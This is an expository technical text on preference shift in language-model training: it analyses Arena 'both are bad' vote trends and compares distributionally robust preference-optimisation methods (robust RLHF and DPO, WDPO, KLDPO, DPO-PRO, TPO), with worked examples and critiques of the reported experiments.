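"Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes on the site in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The difference is small because two large changes nearly cancelled out. The models improved so much that one drawn at random from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. This is covariate shift, because voters saw different responses. On the same pairs of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 17.8 points, which is concept shift if it reflects the voters. By subtraction, better models must have lowered the overall share by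 roughly 17 points, but this is approximate because the site-wide figure includes models that Chen and colleagues excluded.

A developer who compared only the two overall shares would have missed both changes. The correction for prior shift would do almost nothing, because it multiplies the old probability of "both are bad" by 20.6 / 19.4, or 1.06. Importance weighting would address only the change in responses, and it wouldn't be possible here because the old data contain hardly anything to reweight. In August 2024, models rated above every model on the site in May 2023 supplied 80% of the answers.

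The two figures are nearly equal partly by luck. The monthly share fell as low as 13.8% in between and was highest in August. On 7 August 2024, daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500, and the share of rejections on the same pairs jumped by 8.7 points. Standards don't normally rise that much overnight, so a new group of voters or an unrecorded change to the site is more likely. Without that last week, the trend is 1.56 points a month instead of 1.71.

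### After August 2024

Later figures from the site, now called Arena, point in the opposite direction. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, the written version of a talk, Arena's Gostev (2026) reports how often voters rejected both answers in contests between the top 25 models. The rate was roughly 17–20% before reasoning models, about 12% after OpenAI's o1, and about 9% in the latest period.

These figures don't contradict Chen and colleagues, because the top 25 models kept changing. Rejections can fall while voters become stricter, provided the models improve faster than the voters' standards rise. Those standards may also have stopped rising. Gostev warns that prompts and expectations have changed since the site's early days, and without fixed models no one can tell how much each contributed.

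*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) raises a different concern about old votes. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, past comparisons stop representing current performance when users send new prompts and the site retires models. This is covariate shift, which would be a problem even if voters never changed their minds.

No one seems to have independently replicated the Arena study yet, but the data for a partial replication exist. LMArena has released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 with the full text and the "both are bad" votes, so a researcher could check directly whether the prompts became harder. If the earlier trend continued, rejections on the same pairs should have risen by about 5 or 6 points over those months.

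The researcher would have to allow for a new interface that LMArena launched on 27 May. It lets users continue after a vote with two new models, which receive the winning answer as context. About 30% of the votes come from these follow-ups. All of Google's Gemini models did worse in them, and for the two that LMArena examined more closely, the drop was smaller when the earlier answer also came from a Gemini model. The same two models, with unchanged weights, can therefore receive different inputs before and after the launch. The researcher could avoid this by using only the first vote of each session.

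## Training that guards against several kinds of shift

Most of the corrections described so far need some data from July, which a developer who trains a model in January doesn't have. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares for a range of possible changes without estimating any of them. The developer defines an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, and looks for the model that has the lowest loss on the worst distribution in the set:

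minimise over models: [maximum over distributions Q in the set: average loss under Q]

An imaginary adversary sees the model and then picks the distribution on which the model does worst. The developer decides which parts of the data the adversary may change and sets a limit on how far. This limit is called the radius, ρ, and a radius of zero gives ordinary training.

*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives differences between annotators, selection bias and drift over time as reasons to guard against shift when training on preferences. A single method can cover all three if its set of possible distributions includes the shifts they produce.

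### The least favourable mix of raters

In the earlier example, raters in group A prefer the more detailed response 80% of the time and raters in group B 30% of the time. Suppose the developer doesn't know who will judge in July, but expects group A's share to be between 30% and 70%. The pool would then prefer the more detailed response between 45% and 65% of the time.

If the reward model scores the detailed response higher, the adversary picks the mix with the fewest group A raters, and if the model scores it lower, the adversary picks the mix with the most. The worst-case loss is lowest when the model gives both responses the same score and so predicts 50%. If group A's share could only range from 50% to 70%, the model would predict 55%. In each case, the robust prediction is the preference rate closest to 50% that the allowed mixes can produce.

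The robust model, which predicts 50%, has an average loss of 0.69 for every mix. A model trained on January's verdicts has a loss of 0.65 if the pool stays the same and 0.77 if it changes to July's mix. Choosing the robust model therefore raises the loss by 0.04 on January's mix and lowers it by 0.08 on July's.

The usual method, Group DRO, increases the weight of groups with high loss during training. It requires a group label for each training comparison. It can also favour the wrong group, because a high loss may only mean that the group's raters disagree. If they split evenly, their loss can't fall below 0.69, however much weight they get.

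If a reward model is flexible and has enough data, training it to guard against a new mix of prompt groups doesn't change its predictions, because they are already right for every mix.

### What each method allows to vary

Most of the methods below modify DPO, whose loss for one comparison is −log σ(M). The margin M is the policy's implicit score for the winner minus its implicit score for the loser.

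Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, adapt both standard RLHF and DPO. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose two versions of DPO, WDPO and KLDPO. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* introduces DPO-PRO, and Jian and Yang introduce TPO.

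| Method | What the adversary may change | Measure of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distributionally robust reward model and DPO | Whole comparisons | Total variation |
| Distributionally robust policy training | Prompts | Total variation |
| WDPO | Whole comparisons | Wasserstein |
| KLDPO | Whole comparisons | KL divergence |
| DPO-PRO | The preference probability for each input | Chi-squared |
| TPO | Group shares, prompts and verdicts, each within its own limit | Wasserstein |

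None of these methods has a separate uncertainty set for the proportions of verdicts, so none is designed specifically for prior shift. However, an uncertainty set over whole comparisons includes the shift caused by selecting comparisons by their verdicts, if its radius is large enough.

### Sets over whole comparisons

Mandal and colleagues want a model that keeps its performance when the prompts change. Their robust reward model minimises

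maximum over D within ρ of the training data: average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

Here D is a distribution over whole labelled triples of prompt, winner and loser. The paper describes its version of DPO as robust to shifts in the prompts, but the formula varies the distribution of whole triples. Only the policy step of its RLHF method, in which the policy writes new responses to each prompt, varies just the distribution of prompts.

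This makes a large difference in the running example. Of every 100 comparisons in January, the detailed response wins 56 and loses 14 on how-to prompts, and wins 9 and loses 21 on factual ones. Under total variation distance, a radius of 0.2 lets the adversary move 20 of the 100. Against a reward model with exactly the right probabilities, the most damaging move is to turn 20 how-to wins into losses. The mix of prompts stays at 70:30, so the adversary has used the whole allowance on concept shift.

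The model with the lowest worst-case loss predicts that the detailed response wins 57% of the time on how-to prompts and 43% on factual ones, instead of 80% and 30%. If only the prompts change, this model is worse than the ordinary one.

A larger radius makes the problem worse. Covering the fall from 65% to 45% requires a radius of 0.20 if selection by verdict or a change in preferences caused it, and 0.40 if a new mix of prompts did. At a radius of 0.27 or more, the robust model predicts 50% for both types of prompt, so a set that covers all three explanations produces a reward model that has learned nothing about detail.

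In training, Mandal and colleagues apply the adversary to one small batch at a time. In a batch of ten with a radius of 0.2, the two comparisons with the lowest loss get no weight, and the one with the highest loss gets three times its usual weight. At a radius of 1, the highest-loss comparison gets all the weight, even if its loss is high only because the rater made a mistake.

They trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons for evaluating reward models, and the DPO policies on held-out Unified-Feedback data and two other datasets.

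| Radius | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 61.7% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 62.2% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| 0.8 | 54.1% | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

The reward model's best gain, 0.6 points, is about as large as the standard errors. That gain combines a 4.6-point rise on reasoning with a 2.5-point fall on difficult chat questions. Mandal and colleagues say it is unclear why robust training should help with reasoning.

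DPO improved more, but it improved most on Unified-Feedback, where the test data had not shifted, so protection against shift doesn't explain that gain. Giving more weight to comparisons the model gets wrong may have been a better way to train this small model. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the prompt-only set, because every robust policy also learned from a robust reward model.

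### Reweighting and moving comparisons

Xu and colleagues also let the adversary vary the joint distribution of prompt, responses and verdict, within a set defined by either KL or Wasserstein distance. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a KL set only reweights existing comparisons, while a Wasserstein set can also move them to nearby points. If the existing responses are 50 to 250 words long, only a Wasserstein set can include a 500-word response, and only if that response is close enough under the developer's measure of distance.

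Neither worst case is practical to compute exactly for a language model, so Xu and colleagues approximate both. KLDPO weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss / τ), where a smaller τ corresponds to a stronger adversary. With τ = 0.1, a comparison whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. They also use τ = 0.005, where the formula gives a ratio of about 485 million for the same difference in loss. A developer cannot tell from τ how large a change in preferences the model can withstand.

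WDPO adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

loss = DPO loss + ρ × √(average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input)

The penalty is large if small changes to a comparison would change its loss a lot. The theorem behind this approximation assumes that the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This suits uncertainty from a limited sample, but collecting more comparisons in January does not reduce the difference between January's preferences and July's.

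In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained policies on preferences for text that expresses fear and tested them on preferences that moved step by step towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best near its training preferences and deteriorated as the test preferences moved away from them, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable. In another experiment, they trained Llama models on one reward model's preferences and tested them on a public leaderboard. With the 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75, but the multi-step reasoning score fell from 0.44 to 0.36. The leaderboard measures skill, so these scores are weak evidence of how the methods handle changes in what raters prefer.

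Jian and Yang later compared WDPO with ordinary DPO on a similar fear-and-anger task. Under every shift they tried, WDPO was 0.9 to 1.9 points more accurate with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but slightly less accurate with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Sets over the preference probability

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* criticises sets over whole comparisons for letting the adversary put weight on very unlikely prompts and responses. DPO-PRO keeps the inputs fixed and lets only the preference probability vary. If q is the estimated probability that raters prefer A to B, the adversary can choose any p between

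q − √(ρ q(1 − q)) and q + √(ρ q(1 − q))

and the loss for the pair is the largest value of p × loss(A wins) + (1 − p) × loss(B wins). The adversary always chooses the end of the range that contradicts the model, so the solution is a simple formula and training takes hardly any longer. With ρ = 0.1, an estimate of 80% gives a range from 67% to 93%, and the model learns 67%. The effect is a penalty on confidence that is strongest for pairs on which raters are divided.

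DPO-PRO depends on having a probability, q, for each pair. With a single verdict, q is 0 or 1, so the range has no width and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. A developer can instead average several votes, use an AI judge's probabilities, or replace each 1 with a slightly smaller number, though the last option treats every pair as equally uncertain.

The paper leaves the inputs out on the grounds that more data reduces uncertainty about them but not about human preferences. However, more data from January only reduces uncertainty about January's inputs, not about what users will ask in July.

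In the main experiment, the researchers reversed a share of the preferences in UltraFeedback, trained Phi-3-mini on the altered data, and tested it against the original preferences. The table shows win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by a reward model.

| Method | None reversed | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
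| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

According to the text, DPO-PRO wins at every noise level on this measure, but ordinary DPO is ahead in the middle column. The type of noise may explain this. Reversing 30% of preferences turns a true preference rate of 80% into 62%, so an adversary that pulls predictions towards 50% moves them further from the truth. Reversing 60% turns it into 44%, which favours the wrong response, so the same pull moves predictions closer to the truth.

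Results from a second task don't fit this explanation. Llama 3 8B wrote formulas for deciding which mothers in a health programme should get a phone call. With no noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of its comparisons and DPO won 55.0%. With 30% of the labels reversed, DPO-PRO won 63.9% and DPO won 45.0%. These figures may be unstable, because robustness could reduce the harm from noise, but it is hard to see why noise would nearly double DPO-PRO's own win rate.

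### TPO

Jian and Yang give groups, prompts and verdicts separate sets. They start from their three-part split of the data, here for one group, g:

P_g(prompt) × P_g(response pair | prompt) × P_g(verdict | prompt, response pair)

The full dataset mixes the groups in certain shares. The adversary may replace these shares with new ones, ω_g, and may also replace the first and third factors with new distributions, Q_g. Each change has its own radius. The result is

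Q = Σ ω_g × Q_g(prompt) × **P_g(response pair | prompt)** × Q_g(verdict | prompt, response pair)

The adversary can change every factor except the one in bold. If a new policy writes wordier answers to the same prompts within each group, the new data lie outside this set however large the three radii are. Changing the group shares can cover some response shift if the groups differ in their responses, but TPO has no protection specifically for response shift.

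In training, each set becomes a separate operation. For verdicts, the adversary may flip a fraction ρ of the labels, which changes the loss to

−log σ(M) + ρ × max(M, 0)

Ordinary DPO keeps lowering its loss on a pair as the margin widens. With the added term, the best margin for a single verdict is log((1 − ρ) / ρ), which is 2.94 for ρ = 0.05 and falls to zero at ρ = 0.5.

For prompts, TPO slightly changes each prompt's numerical representation in the direction that increases the loss and leaves the responses unchanged. This is more like rewording a prompt than switching from how-to questions to factual ones. It also departs from the factorisation, in which a new prompt would come with responses written for it. For groups, TPO gives more weight to those with the highest loss, as Group DRO does.

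Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, let only the ranking of a list of responses vary. For a list of two, their loss is identical to TPO's loss for verdicts. Their online version deals with response shift by sampling new responses from the current policy. These responses then have to be ranked, and in their experiments a reward model does this.

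Jian and Yang tested TPO with preferences for fear and anger. They changed the proportions of six groups in the group test, replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym in the prompt test, and moved the criterion from mostly fear to mostly anger in the preference test. The table shows average accuracy over three runs with Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Test data | DPO | TPO, groups only | TPO, prompts only | TPO, verdicts only | Full TPO |
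|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 86.9% | 84.9% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 87.0% |
| Groups | 81.8% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Prompts | 83.2% | 83.5% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 85.5% |
| Preferences | 82.9% | 82.3% | 85.0% | 83.3% | 85.4% |

Full TPO did best in every row, and with three other models it beat DPO by 1.1 to 5.2 points on average. But the parts did not always work best against the shifts they are meant for. When preferences changed, protecting only the prompts gave 85.0%, and protecting only the verdicts gave 83.3%. The prompt perturbations may work mainly as general regularisation, which discourages the model from relying on fine details of its training data.

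The shifts were also mild. Ordinary DPO lost only four points when the mix moved from mostly fear to mostly anger, so it still ranked most test pairs correctly. The groups were clusters of similar text rather than groups of raters, so the experiment doesn't show how TPO handles a change of raters.

### Choosing the radius without seeing the shift

The developer has to choose the radius before knowing which shift will occur. A radius that is too small leaves out the real shift, while one that is too large discards information from the training data. In Mandal and colleagues' tests, the best radius was 0.2 for the reward model, 0.4 for DPO on MT-Bench and 0.8 for DPO on HHH Alignment, values a developer could not have picked without the test results.

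Jian and Yang chose their radii by accuracy on validation data with no shift. This is realistic, but it favours small radii because protection against shift does not help on such data. They found that the radius for verdicts mattered most and that large values reduced accuracy. They list better rules for choosing radii as future work.

Protecting the wrong part of the data can also lower accuracy. In the table above, protecting only the groups lowered accuracy by 2.0 points when nothing had shifted and by 0.6 points when preferences had shifted. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) lists excessive caution and extra computation as common limitations of robust methods. Computation seems to be the smaller problem for TPO, which added about 15 minutes to a training run with a 1-billion-parameter model on two GPUs.

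Robust training may also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove that WDPO's estimation error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−¼), compared with n^(−½) for ordinary DPO. They attribute the slower rate to the difficulty of analysing the robust loss and leave open whether a better proof would give a faster one.

### A lasting change in preferences

An ambiguity set stays centred on the old data. In the concept shift example, raters' preference for detail falls from 80% to 60% on how-to prompts and from 30% to 10% on factual ones. For DPO-PRO's set to contain both of July's values, ρ must be at least 0.25. At that radius, the robust model correctly predicts 60% on how-to prompts. On factual prompts it predicts 50% instead of 10%, because the range around 30% extends past 50%.

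The adversary pulls both predictions towards 50%, but July's raters favoured detail less than January's did on both types of prompt. The robust model's average loss in July is 0.68, the same as that of January's ordinary model. A model retrained on July's verdicts would reach 0.57. Robust training has gained nothing here, even though the true preferences are inside the set, because it limits the worst loss and doesn't estimate the direction of the change.

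A developer can combine robust training with new labels by centring the uncertainty set on recent comparisons and re-centring it after each round of labelling. One way to do this is to give older comparisons less weight. The radius then only has to cover what might change before the next round.
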